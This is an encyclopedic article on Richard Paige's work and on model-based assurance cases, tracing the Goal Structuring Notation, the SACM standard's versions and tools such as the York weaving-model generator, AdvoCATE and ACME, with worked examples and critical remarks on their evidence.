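# Richard Paige and model-based assurance cases using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

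## Assurance cases, GSN and the first SACM standard, to 2014

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property people depend on, usually safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Most engineers write these arguments as documents or diagrams. Model-based assurance means storing the argument as structured data, so that programs can check it, fill in parts of it and link it to the system's design. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard format for this data. It comes from the Object Management Group (OMG), a non-profit consortium that sets standards for the computer industry.

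Richard Paige is a professor of software engineering at McMaster University in Hamilton, Canada. According to his own page, *Richard Paige*, he worked full-time at the University of York from July 2001 to December 2018, where he held the Chair of Enterprise Systems, and joined McMaster in January 2019. He has directed the McMaster Centre for Software Certification. At York he was on the team that developed Epsilon, a family of languages and tools for working with models, according to McMaster University's profile, *Dr. Richard Paige*.

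Paige co-wrote only part of the work on model-based assurance cases that came out of these two universities. He was fourth of five authors on *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), in which Hawkins, Habli and colleagues generated an argument from design models. His later papers with McMaster colleagues concern a framework called Workflow+, and include *Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (2023) and *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (2025). He did not co-write the best-known exposition of SACM, *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), which is by Ran Wei, Tim Kelly, Xiaotian Dai, Shuai Zhao and Richard Hawkins, all then at York.

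### What an assurance case is for

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the recommendation that companies explicitly argue that a system is safe came after disasters such as a factory explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, nuclear, aviation, medical, defence and other organisations now use safety cases, and regulators in some of these industries require one before they certify a system.

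A supplier gives the argument to the company buying the system, an operator gives it to a regulator, and independent assessors check it for flaws. The claim they judge is always that the system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment, so a case for a pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

For a long time engineers wrote these arguments as ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues write that the language was often ambiguous, that cross-references interrupted the main argument, and that nothing ensured two readers had understood the same argument. The most common remedy is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers devised in the early 1990s on a project called ASAM-II, whose partners included Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace. According to York's account, REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the industrial users wanted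 to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments with methods for breaking down requirements into goals.

An April 2012 draft of the SACM standard, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2012), includes a small example of the notation for an industrial press. The top element is a *goal*, a rectangle containing the claim that the logic of the press's control system is free of faults. Below it is a *strategy*, a parallelogram that describes how smaller goals add up to the larger one, in this case by arguing that all identified software hazards are absent. A *context* element beside the strategy refers to the list of those hazards. Two smaller goals follow, one for each hazard. The first is that the press can open unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails, and the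 second is that it can close unintentionally only if a component fails. Both are supported by *solutions*, circles that refer to evidence. The evidence consists of a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident (a hand trapped in the press) to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and the results of tests aimed at the hazards.

GSN has two more core elements, which the press example lacks. An *assumption*, an oval with the letter A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives an example that would fit the press, that all credible hazards have been identified. A *justification*, an oval with the letter J, explains why the author thinks a claim or strategy is acceptable, for instance because an industry standard permits it. An assumption applies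 to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. SupportedBy, with a solid head, runs from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it. InContextOf, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. An author who draws SupportedBy arrows asserts that the lower claims together are enough to establish the upper one. That assertion may be wrong, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not make an argument true. In the press example, if the list of hazards omits one, both of the smaller goals can be true while the top claim is false. The diagram shows the hazard list in a separate box, so an assessor can see it and question it.

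### From a drawing to a model

An engineer can draw the press argument in any diagramming program, but the file records only shapes, lines and their positions, not that a circle stands for evidence. Suppose the engineer draws a SupportedBy arrow from the strategy straight to the fault tree analysis. Core GSN does not allow this. SupportedBy may run only from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. The restriction makes sense because a strategy only describes a step of reasoning and makes no claim that evidence could support. The diagramming program still accepts the arrow, so a human reviewer has to catch the mistake.

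A metamodel defines the kinds of element a model may contain and how they may be connected. If the engineer builds the same argument as a model that follows a GSN metamodel, the file contains an element of type Strategy, an element of type Solution, and a SupportedBy link from the Strategy to the Solution. A program can check the types at both ends of every link and report this one as invalid. Wei and colleagues use this rule to illustrate what automatic checking offers. A program can also look for loops, because GSN forbids a goal from supporting itself, even indirectly.

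Such a check needs more than the metamodel. In its *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), the working group leaves the rules for valid GSN arguments to the notation's own standard, so a tool builder has to write them as additional constraints. All of these checks cover only the form of an argument. A program can confirm that every claim in the press argument leads down to some piece of evidence, but an engineer has to judge whether the fault tree analysis is any good.

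Model-driven engineering is development in which models are the main artefacts and programs check, query and transform them. Epsilon has separate languages for several of these tasks, and Hawkins and colleagues single out four as useful for assurance cases. The Epsilon Object Language queries and modifies models. The Epsilon Transformation Language turns one model into another, and the Epsilon Generation Language turns a model into text, such as a report. The Epsilon Validation Language checks constraints, so it is well suited to the rule about strategies and solutions. Wei and colleagues write that model-driven engineering has been proven to improve consistency and productivity significantly, but this claim is about software development in general. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people who write and review assurance cases see the same gains.

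### Patterns, and filling them in by hand

Arguments about similar systems tend to resemble each other, and Tim Kelly at York developed a way of recording the successful ones for reuse. An argument pattern is a template whose placeholders, called roles, stand for facts about a particular system and appear in curly braces. A pattern behind the press argument might contain the goal "{Hazard} can only occur as a result of component failure" (an illustrative wording, not taken from a published pattern). Instantiating this pattern means making one copy of the goal for each hazard on the list and replacing the role with that hazard.

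GSN has symbols for this second kind of decision. A solid ball on an arrow means the author must repeat the branch below it some number of times. A hollow ball makes the branch optional, and a solid diamond offers a choice, such as one of three possible supporting goals. Another mark shows that an element still contains an unfilled role, and the author normally has to clear all such marks before delivering the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also wants each pattern to come with a written description of its intent, when it applies and what work remains after someone uses it.

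When Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2015, engineers did all this by hand. They found the facts in design and analysis documents, or asked another engineer, and typed them into the pattern. They settled the choices and optional branches by experience and judgement, so two competent people could fill in the same pattern differently. The dependencies between the argument and the design also stayed implicit. If a later analysis of the press found a third software hazard, the argument would still have two branches and look complete, and the gap would remain unless somebody remembered to compare the argument with the new list of hazards. Paige and his co-authors set out to solve this problem with a weaving model, which records the links between a pattern's roles and the design information that should fill them.

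### How the OMG assembled SACM

Automatic checks work across tools only if the tools share a format. Several GSN tools of this period stored arguments as models, but each had its own metamodel, so an argument built in one might not open correctly in another. A shared metamodel would let a supplier and a regulator use different software on the same case.

SACM began as two projects inside the OMG's Systems Assurance Task Force. One produced a metamodel for arguments and the other a metamodel for evidence, and both were finished around mid-2010. Because the subjects were closely related, the OMG gave both metamodels to a single group to complete. According to the OMG's history in *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), that group joined them in spring 2012 by placing a top-level container over the two, without changing either much. The contributors were Adelard, Benchmark Consulting,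 Computer Sciences Corporation, KDM Analytics, Lockheed Martin and the University of York.

The join between the argument and evidence metamodels is easy to see in the April 2012 draft. The argument metamodel takes up about a dozen pages and the evidence metamodel about seventy. Much of the evidence part reads like a manual for a court, covering who created a document, who has had custody of it since, whether it is an original or a copy, and which standard of proof the whole collection has to meet. The two parts also duplicate each other. Each has its own class for claims, and the argument part's AssertedEvidence relationship, which connects a claim to its evidence, has much the same purpose as the evidence part's Supports relationship.

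The draft gives the press argument twice, once as a GSN diagram and once as machine-readable XML, with a table for converting between them. A GSN goal becomes a Claim and a strategy becomes an ArgumentReasoning element. Solutions and contexts both become InformationElements, so a program can tell them apart only by the kind of link attached. The table has no entry for assumptions or justifications.

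The annex also has inconsistencies that matter more for software than for human readers. In the XML, the source of a link between a claim and its evidence is the claim, but the conversion table puts the source at the arrowhead, which in GSN is the evidence end. The draft's only other example, a security argument about Bluetooth, attaches its strategy to the inference between claims, whereas the press example attaches its strategies to the smaller claims. Tool builders who followed different parts of the annex could produce files with conflicting records of what supports what.

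Later papers give conflicting dates for version 1.0. Hawkins and colleagues cite it as 2013, while Wei and colleagues say June 2015. The OMG's catalogue supports the earlier date. It lists January 2013 for version 1.0, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2013), and June 2015 for version 1.1, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2015), so Wei and colleagues seem to have given the revision's date for the original.

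The OMG had wanted version 1.1 to merge the two halves properly, support GSN more fully and add patterns. Its members had a draft of a merged metamodel by a meeting in Berlin in the summer of 2013, but they judged the changes too large for a point release. Version 1.1 instead tidied up terminology and some logical problems and left the underlying metamodel substantially as it was. Version 2 integrated the two halves in 2018.

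### What was missing in 2014

In 2014 Jose Luis de la Vara of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway looked for evidence of how people were using the new standard, because the OMG's document contained little about how to use SACM or about its benefits and limits. For *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM*, he searched Google and Google Scholar and found 44 publications. He discarded 19 that merely acknowledged SACM's existence or repeated another paper's points, then added three he already knew of, leaving 28.

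In 15 of the 28 publications, the authors only pointed to a possible connection between their work and SACM, or suggested that someone might investigate one. Six publications concerned tools. The tools did not seem to follow the latest version of the standard, and de la Vara could not establish whether they implemented all of it or only part. Safety was the subject of 22 of the 28 publications, and people connected with one European research project, OPENCOSS, had taken part in 12 of those 22.

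He considered the shortage of worked examples the standard's main weakness. The OMG's document had only two small ones, the press and Bluetooth arguments, and elsewhere in the literature he found only one realistic and reasonably detailed example, in a 2011 book on system assurance. The vast majority of SACM's classes and associations appeared in none of these examples, and he wrote that one could therefore argue there was no evidence anyone needed them. He also reported complaints that some evidence classes seemed redundant or overlapping and that the notion of evidence itself was unclear, though he allowed that a few of these complaints might come from misreadings that better examples would have prevented.

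De la Vara, the only reviewer, was not neutral. OPENCOSS helped to fund his work, and the criticism of redundant classes came largely from a paper he had co-written. Anyone can still check his main complaint by counting the examples in the standard. He first asked for larger examples and detailed analyses. He also wanted studies of SACM for properties other than safety and security, clearer accounts of how it related to other approaches, and some indication of how much interest universities and industry had in it. Companies had helped to write the standard, but he found no information on whether the wider group of companies that used structured arguments wanted it. He thought they would probably need to see its benefits quantified before adopting it.

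## 2015: generating an assurance case from design models

Hawkins and colleagues write that many arguments in finished assurance cases have been called "cartoon arguments" because they follow a common high-level pattern and contain too little detail about the system itself. A reviewer may not be able to tell which part of the design a claim is about. Their program addresses this by filling in the pattern directly from the design models.

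The paper appeared at a symposium on high-assurance systems in Daytona Beach, Florida, in January 2015. D-MILS, a European Union project on high-security systems that run across a network, partly funded the work. A D-MILS notice describes the paper as the work of project members Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly with York colleagues. The paper does not describe Paige's contribution, but its software runs on Epsilon, and he and his co-author Dimitris Kolovos had co-written the Epsilon handbook.

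### Patterns, system models and the weaving model

The program takes a GSN pattern, one or more models of the system, and a weaving model that connects them.

The authors built a graphical editor for drawing patterns because people usually write patterns in discussion with others and want to see a diagram. The editor saves each pattern as an XML file that stores the fixed words and the roles separately, so the program can identify which words to replace.

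To store patterns this way, they needed a GSN metamodel. The GSN standard did not yet have one, so they extended SACM. They added four subclasses of SACM's Claim class, for goals, assumptions, justifications, and contexts that assert something. This gave assumptions and justifications the place they had lacked in the 2012 draft's conversion table. For patterns, they added a GSN_Choice element and the attributes choice and multiplicity, which record the diamonds and balls drawn on GSN arrows. They intended to propose the metamodel for the second issue of the GSN standard.

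The roles in the pattern determine which system models the program needs. The paper's example is an argument about how a component behaves when it fails. The component's name comes from a design model in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing a system's components and connections, and the kinds of error come from an AADL error model. The effects of each error come from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines the ways each part can fail and the consequences. A stage of the analysis comes from a model of the FMEA process.

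Engineers normally keep FMEA results in a plain table and describe the process in a document or flow chart, so somebody has to convert these into models before the program can use them. The researchers converted one FMEA flow chart. If a model is missing, the program leaves the roles that depend on it unfilled, and a person fills them in later.

A single design model rarely contains all the information needed for an assurance case. In *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation*, a companion paper that Paige did not co-write, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly point out that an assurance case contains arguments both that the risks are under control and that the reader should have confidence in that conclusion. An AADL model can list the components and their required properties, but it does not normally record how engineers carried out the verification or whether their tools were trustworthy.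 The program therefore has to get that information from models of the process and the tools.

Some links in the weaving model connect a role in the pattern to a type of element in the design language's metamodel. Others connect the metamodels to each other, for example to record that failure modes in an FMEA correspond to error types in the AADL error model.

Because the links point to types, one weaving model can serve every design written in the same language. If an engineer adds a component, the program only has to run again, but a change to the pattern or the metamodel may require changing the weaving model too. SACM version 2 later offered an alternative within the standard itself.

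### How the program fills in a pattern

The main program is in the Epsilon Object Language (EOL). Its published pseudocode works as follows.

1. The program goes through the elements of the pattern. If an element has no role to fill, the program copies it to the output unchanged.
2. If an element does have a role to fill, the program checks the arrow that leads to it. An ordinary arrow calls for one instance, and an arrow with a multiplicity mark calls for several.
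3. To fill a role, the program finds the role in the weaving model and reads off the type of design element linked to it. It then searches the design model for elements of that type, extracts their information, and writes a new GSN element with an arrow leading to it.
4. To find out how many copies to make, the program looks up the multiplicity role in the same way and counts the matching design elements. It repeats the GSN element that many times, along with everything beneath it.
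5. The program copies the pattern's relationships to the output.

The other Epsilon languages support this core. The Transformation Language (ETL) can prepare awkward inputs, and the Generation Language (EGL) writes the result as a GSN model, plain text or a table. The Validation Language (EVL) can check the argument and its relationship to the system models.

The pseudocode is only a sketch. According to its comments, it leaves out choices and does not show how the program uses links between element types to find the relevant parts of the design. Taken literally, it would never finish, because the routine that makes several copies calls the general routine for each copy, which finds the same multiplicity mark and calls the copying routine again. The real program must avoid this, since it produced output, but anyone rebuilding it from the paper would have to work out how.

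### The cryptographic controller

The paper's worked example is a controller that encrypts messages. It comes from an earlier report by John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. Messages arrive unencrypted from a "red" network and leave on a "black" network. The controller encrypts the content of each message but not its header, because the black network needs the header to route the message. The overall security policy is that no unencrypted content may reach the black network.

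The software has four components. *Red* receives each message and *black* sends it out. Between red and black, *crypto* must encrypt everything that leaves on its outgoing channel, and *bypass* must let only valid headers through. If both meet these requirements, and components can interact only along the paths in the design, faulty or malicious software in red or black cannot break the policy, so engineers have to trust only crypto and bypass.

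The top goal of the pattern is that the system enforces its security or safety policy. One branch argues that the components together guarantee the policy. The other argues over each trusted component. The arrow below that strategy has a multiplicity role, "no. of trusted software components", and leads to the goal that trusted software component X enforces its local policy.

The program finds the multiplicity role in the weaving model, follows its link to a type in the AADL metamodel, and counts the matching elements in the controller's AADL model. The count should be two, so the program should then write one goal stating that crypto enforces its local policy and another stating that bypass does.

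This works only if the AADL model and the weaving model together distinguish trusted components from the others. Counting every software component would give four, and the argument would include unnecessary goals for red and black. The authors say the program generated a complete model of the argument, but they do not print it, so readers cannot check that it contains the right two goals.

### What the tool produced for Starlight

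The D-MILS project's *D4.3 Integration of formal evidence and expression in MILS assurance case* (2015) includes the tool's output for another small system, Starlight. Starlight's user can switch between a high-security and a low-security side, and commands sent while the high side is active must stay invisible to the low side. The multiplicity mechanism worked, and the tool wrote a goal for each of the four software components that the argument treats as trusted. The tool also listed the claims that still needed support, which shows the developer what work remains.

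In four places in the output, the tool inserted an error message because it could not find the information for a context element. The output file also classes one assumption, that the required properties are complete and correct, as a goal, although the accompanying diagram shows it as an assumption. A program reading the file would therefore treat it as a claim that needs support.

The most serious fault concerns security. Starlight's design file contains three formal properties. Two have their formula in a field called "name", but the third, labelled as the secure property, has its formula in a field called "value" and only the word "any" in "name". The tool evidently read the "name" field each time, so it generated a claim that "any" is satisfied in the system model. The project's own summary repeats this claim without comment. In the diagram it looks like the other two, so a hurried reviewer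 could easily miss that it is meaningless.

### The claimed benefits

The most straightforward benefit is repeatability, because the program applies the same rules every time, whoever runs it. The authors also expect rules to settle the choices and optional branches, where people are most likely to differ, but the pseudocode doesn't include this part.

The claim about traceability is based on the weaving model, which records the kind of design element each role depends on. In the printed Starlight file, the generated claims contain the components' names as ordinary text, with no direct link to the design elements. To trace a claim to its source, an engineer has to go back through the weaving model and match the names.

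When information is missing, the program cannot fill a role, so it flags the gap. The Starlight error messages show this working to some extent. But the program can find only gaps in the information that the pattern requires, and it accepted the word "any" as valid information.

Validation was still only planned in October 2015, when the D-MILS project said that nobody had yet implemented checks of the argument's structure or of its agreement with the system models. EVL is well suited to checking that evidence covers every claim, or that the evidence cited in the argument matches the project's actual data.

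The authors also hope that the argument can develop alongside the design. In the press example, if an analyst found a third hazard and added it to a model the program reads, rerunning the program would produce a third branch. But engineers are supposed to finish the undeveloped parts of the generated argument by hand, and the paper does not explain how a rerun would preserve their additions.

### AdvoCATE and its data tables

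The closest existing tool was AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, which could fill in patterns automatically from a table. Each column stood for a pattern element with a placeholder, and each row contained the values for one path through the pattern and the place to attach the new branch.

Nested lists in the table show which claims belong together. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Denney and Pai (2015) give a small example with three levels of goals, where the row contains *a* for the top level, [*b*, *c*] for the middle and ([*d*, *e*], [*f*, *g*, *h*]) for the bottom. The brackets put *d* and *e* under *b*, and the other three under *c*. A count of five bottom-level goals would not show this grouping. The York program has to recover it from relationships in the design model, but its pseudocode omits this step. Denney and Pai also define when a table fits a pattern. For instance, the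 number of values must stay within the pattern's limits, and every element must have a chain of parents above it.

Hawkins and his co-authors objected that somebody first has to copy the data from the models into the table, and may misread or mistype it. An example in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2022) happens to illustrate the danger. A hazard table for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft, lists requirement RF.166, that all fasteners must have locking mechanisms. In AdvoCATE's table and in the generated argument, the number is RG.166. The hazard behind it, a mechanical decoupling, has also changed from a "cause" to a "mode". These may only be slips in preparing the paper's figures, but anyone who searched the argument for RF.166 would not find it.

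The tools differ less than this objection implies. AdvoCATE can also fill its table automatically, as it does with results from AutoCert, which the NASA team used to verify the Swift's autopilot code. The York method still involves manual work, because the D-MILS team drew its weaving models by hand in yEd, a general diagramming program. A wrong link in a weaving model also affects every argument generated with it, while a typing error in a table affects only one. The York method's advantage is that engineers can review the links once and reuse them for many designs.

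AdvoCATE had much better evidence that it could handle large arguments. Denney and Pai report that NASA colleagues used its approach to generate an argument with well over 2,000 elements, covering more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. Denney and Pai mention the York weaving model among several tools about which little information was available.

### How far the evidence goes

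The 2015 paper states that its evaluation focused on showing the method was feasible, and that more work was needed to find out whether it would scale up or work on systems and patterns from industry. The plan was to try patterns that a working group on automotive safety cases was developing. The paper does not compare the time an engineer needs, or the number of mistakes in the resulting argument, with and without the tool. It also gives no figures for the effort of building the metamodels, patterns and weaving model. A company would have to recover that effort over several projects before it saved anything.

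People still write the patterns by hand, and the authors expect this to continue because it takes a deep understanding of what makes a particular kind of system safe. D-MILS needed twelve patterns for its own family of systems. In *Developing Assurance Cases for D-MILS Systems*, a paper on the same controller without Paige, Hawkins, Kelly and Habli expected to automate nearly all of the top-level pattern but much less of the argument that engineers had translated the design correctly into working configuration files. They too left full-scale industrial case studies for future work.

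### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Even a perfect version of the tool would leave some questions open. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from what the engineers say they know. Epistemic doubt is about the knowledge itself, such as whether they have found all the hazards or understood the environment.

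Rushby thinks engineers could largely eliminate logic doubt by expressing the argument in a formal language and having a program check each step. He illustrates the limits of this with a computer-checked proof that God exists. The proof is formally correct, and most readers will respond by looking very carefully at its premises. He considers epistemic doubt the main challenge in safety cases, and suspects the hardest part will be justifying a claim of completeness, for example that nobody has missed a hazard.

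The York tool's claims are ordinary sentences, and no program proves that the lower ones imply the upper ones. Engineers have to judge that when they review the pattern, so the tool does not remove logic doubt in Rushby's sense. In the D-MILS paper, Hawkins and colleagues say the method helps people assess epistemic doubt, because it compares the argument systematically with models of the system. This is true in a limited sense, since the tool can reveal that the argument needs a fact the models do not contain, but it cannot detect that a model is wrong. If the real controller had a connection from red to black that the AADL model omitted, the tool would still generate the same two goals for crypto and bypass. Both goals could be true, and unencrypted messages could still leak.

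They think engineers should leave the repetitive copying to the program and spend their time reviewing the result. The project does not try to establish whether the list of required security and safety properties is complete. Their pattern includes this as a claim that someone must support elsewhere, through the system's hazard and security analysis.

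## SACM version 2, its tools and their limits, 2016 to 2026

Version 2 of SACM lets authors store links inside the assurance case that the 2015 program kept in a separate weaving model. The OMG released it in March 2018. A year later Ran Wei and colleagues, who call themselves the standard's principal contributors, published the main explanation of how to use it. Wei, Tim Kelly and Richard Hawkins did much of this work, and Paige's part was indirect. Wei and colleagues cite the 2015 paper among their reasons for supporting automatic instantiation. They also wrote their translation programs in the Epsilon Transformation Language, which Paige introduced with Dimitris Kolovos and Fiona Polack in 2008.

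### What version 2 adds to GSN

SACM 2 has five components. The Base component defines what all elements share, such as names and descriptions. The Argumentation component covers claims and the links between them, and the Artifact component covers evidence, including who produced it and by what technique. The Terminology component holds the vocabulary for the claims. The AssuranceCase component supplies the packages that contain everything else.

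The vocabulary makes the clearest difference to traceability. In GSN, "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated" is only text, so a program cannot identify H1 as an entry in a hazard log. In SACM, the author can define "Hazard" as a Category, "H1" as a Term, and "sufficiently mitigated" as an Expression, a phrase that other claims can reuse. The Term stores the location of the hazard log and a query that retrieves the entry for H1. A tool that runs the query can take a reviewer from the claim to that entry, whereas the Starlight output contained component names only as ordinary text. The query does not define sufficient mitigation.

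Each claim is also marked as asserted, assumed, axiomatic (an agreed fact), in need of support, defeated, or cited from elsewhere. GSN assumptions become assumed claims, and GSN justifications become axiomatic claims. An author can also attach a claim about another claim, for example to argue that the evidence for that other claim deserves confidence.

When Wei and colleagues compared GSN with SACM in 2019, GSN had no equivalent of SACM's defeated claim. Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli, in *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM*, give an example about software that diagnoses retinal disease. The software first draws a map of the tissue in an eye scan, and one claim concerns how well this map agrees with one drawn by hand. Selviandro and colleagues add imaginary counter-evidence, connect it to the claim with a counter relationship, and mark the claim as defeated,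 so the objection stays in the case where a reviewer can see it.

### Translating GSN into SACM

Most engineers already used GSN, so Wei and colleagues wrote a GSN metamodel that extends SACM's classes, and a program that translates GSN models into SACM. Much of the translation is renaming. A goal becomes a Claim, a module becomes an ArgumentPackage, and a solution becomes an ArtifactReference, which points to a record of the evidence.

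SACM links run from the support to the claim, the reverse of GSN's arrows. The 2012 draft was inconsistent about the direction. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* now states the reversal explicitly.

Strategies take more work to convert. In the press example, the strategy of arguing over all identified hazards is a box between the top goal and the two hazard goals. SACM's counterpart, ArgumentReasoning, is a note attached to a link, and claims cannot connect to it directly. The program therefore finds the goals above and below the strategy, creates a single inference from the two hazard claims to the top claim, and attaches the strategy's text to that inference as its reasoning. The whole step is now one element, and SACM lets people challenge links as well as claims, so a reviewer who thinks the hazard list is incomplete can dispute the inference while accepting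 both hazard claims.

The club's translation code, which it prints in full, loses some information about patterns. The rules for SupportedBy arrows copy the two ends but not the marks for repeated or optional branches. A goal that is both undeveloped and waiting for a role to be filled matches none of the conditions in the goal rule, so it becomes an ordinary claim that shows neither fact. SCSC's *SACM 2.1 Argumentation Example* therefore overstates the case for patterns, at least with this code, when it states that a program can fully translate GSN diagrams.

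### Joining two cases for train control

Large systems often combine parts from different suppliers, each with its own assurance case. Wei and colleagues use a simplified example from the European Train Control System to show how SACM joins such cases. That system has equipment on the train and beside the track.

The top claim of the on-board case, G2, is that the on-board equipment is safe. Its supplier may not want to publish the whole argument, so the package has an interface that exposes only a citation of G2. The trackside case exposes its top claim, G3, in the same way. An engineer creates a third package with a binding that connects the two interfaces. The binding contains a new claim, G1, that the train control system is safe, supported by the citations of G2 and G3. A citation takes its status from the claim it cites, so if someone later defeats G2, the combined case should reflect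 that.

The binding does not establish that two safe parts make a safe system. In an invented example, the on-board case assumes that trackside messages always arrive within one second, but the trackside case guarantees only that they arrive within two. Both top claims could be true in their own cases, and the binding would still be valid SACM. Wei and colleagues warn about such dependencies and leave the developers of each case to identify them.

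GSN already had modules, but Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) write in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)* that industry had been slow to adopt them, even after an avionics industry group showed how modular cases could work for real systems. They considered SACM an ideal way to support modular cases, but asked how far it could overcome the obstacles to adoption.

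### Patterns without a weaving model

SACM 2's ImplementationConstraint element can hold a rule for filling in a pattern. The author could attach a query for trusted software components to the claim itself, instead of linking the role "trusted software component" to the design through a weaving model. Each new claim could also keep a link to the pattern element it came from.

This would remove one file and the need for special extensions to GSN, but somebody would still have to write the query, and a program would have to run it. In 2019 no program did, and Wei and colleagues listed using Epsilon programs inside ImplementationConstraints as future work.

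York researchers Yan, Foster and Habli later described another way to generate SACM cases in *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering* (2021). They pointed out that the weaving method could not use hazard analyses in spreadsheets, their usual form. It therefore could not produce the upper part of a safety case, where the argument moves from hazards to safety requirements. They converted the spreadsheet into a model and wrote the pattern directly into the Epsilon transformation rules, so they needed neither a weaving model nor a separate pattern model. However, changing the pattern means changing code, and fewer safety engineers can do that than can edit a diagram.

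The team then extended the method to evidence. *Model-Based Generation of Hazard-Driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2022) includes an example based on a safety requirement that an operator can take control of a system when required. The team's program turns this requirement into a claim, and then into a formal statement that the "operator control" state is reachable. A model checker, which explores a model's possible behaviours, tests the statement, and the result goes back into the assurance case as evidence. But the state counts as reachable if any sequence of events leads to it, while the requirement is that the operator can take control whenever it is needed. A positive result therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the argument.

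### ACME and machine-checked cases

Wei and colleagues built a tool called ACME, originally the Assurance Case Modelling Environment. SACM had no symbols of its own in 2019, so users drew arguments in GSN and used SACM's other components for evidence and vocabulary. ACME could translate the GSN arguments into SACM and had Epsilon built in. Rules for checking the form of an argument were still future work.

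By 2020 ACME also worked with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes an implementation of SACM inside Isabelle that lets a claim refer directly to a theorem. Isabelle checks that the theorem exists and that the reference is of the right type, and repeats the check whenever someone edits the document.

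Foster and colleagues tried this on Tokeneer, a door-entry system that researchers have long used to test formal methods. They proved three security properties that the system's original developers had argued only semi-formally. They also found that the original specification omitted a few conditions that the proofs required, omissions that a check of the argument's layout could not have found.

### The underwater vehicle

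Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) gave the largest demonstration of ACME in *ACCESS*. ACCESS is a seven-step method in which engineers develop a system and its assurance case together. The main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. The vehicle could hit an obstacle or cause a splash that endangers workers and equipment nearby.

A controller called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot. When the vehicle gets close to an obstacle while running autonomously, the controller should switch to a high-caution mode and reduce the vehicle's speed to 0.1 metres per second. The team modelled this behaviour in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software in which diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning.

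In ACME, each piece of evidence has a record that gives the location of a file and a rule for checking the evidence. The rule is stored in an ImplementationConstraint, an element that Wei and colleagues had earlier proposed for filling in patterns. When an engineer selects "evaluate", ACME runs the rules and marks the parts of the argument whose evidence fails.

One rule reads a spreadsheet of component failures for the power supply of a proximity sensor. It calculates the share of the safety-related failure rate that does not come from uncovered faults, and requires more than 90%. In the published rows, the safety-related components have a combined failure rate of 129 per billion hours, of which safety mechanisms leave 8.5 uncovered. The result is 1 − 8.5/129, or about 93%, so the design passes. If a designer removed error correction from the microcontroller's memory, the figure would fall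 to about 17%, and ACME would report a failure the next time someone ran the evaluation.

Another rule checks the controller's model for the transitions that should lead to high-caution mode. Its reliability depends heavily on the person who writes it. The paper names the transitions as t4, t5 and t6, but the code looks up t4, t6 and t7. For t4, the code checks the trigger condition but not the mode the transition leads to, so the published check would still pass if an engineer redirected t4 to the wrong mode.

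ACME sends Isabelle a proof for a third claim, that the controller cannot deadlock. When the team deliberately introduced an error, ACME displayed it beside the evidence. ACME can also translate the whole argument into Isabelle's version of SACM to check its structure. The case was unfinished and still needed support for the claims that testing had validated the software and that RoboChart was a suitable language.

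### Checking the case while the system runs

Wei and colleagues had argued in 2019 that robots and other adaptive systems need assurance cases that programs can evaluate during operation, because designers cannot foresee every situation. In the ACCESS paper they tried this with the vehicle's obstacle sensor. A program checks every 50 milliseconds whether six values are within range. For example, the distances to the obstacle must be within 50 metres in either direction, and its depth must be between 0 and 10 metres (metres are inferred, because the rule gives no units). If a value is out of range, that part of the assurance case becomes invalid. The program only reports this and leaves the response to the vehicle.

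The test used simulated data because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' statement elsewhere in the paper that both example systems were deployed in a realistic environment.

The range test also misses a sensor that never sends a reading. All six values are zero before any data arrives, zero is within every range, and the rule does not check the time stamp. The case would therefore continue to show the claim about obstacle data as valid.

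### The time trial

The ACCESS paper compares working time, which the 2015 paper did not. Three engineers with similar expertise each developed two subsystems, the power supply and a navigation unit for a search-and-rescue robot. One worked entirely by hand, one used modelling tools without ACME, and one used ACME.

| Minutes | By hand | Models without ACME | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply: planning and argument (steps 1–3) | 125 | 86 | 79 |
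| Power supply: checking and evaluation (steps 4–5) | 380 | 99 | 4 |
| Power supply: runtime case (steps 6–7) | not possible | 77 | 4 |
| Power supply: total | 505 | 262 | 87 |
| Navigation unit: total | 1,143 | 502 | 105 |

The five steps that all three engineers completed for the power supply took 505 minutes by hand, 185 with models and 83 with ACME. The two engineers who used models spent nearly the same time planning and writing the argument, so ACME's advantage came almost entirely from the later steps.

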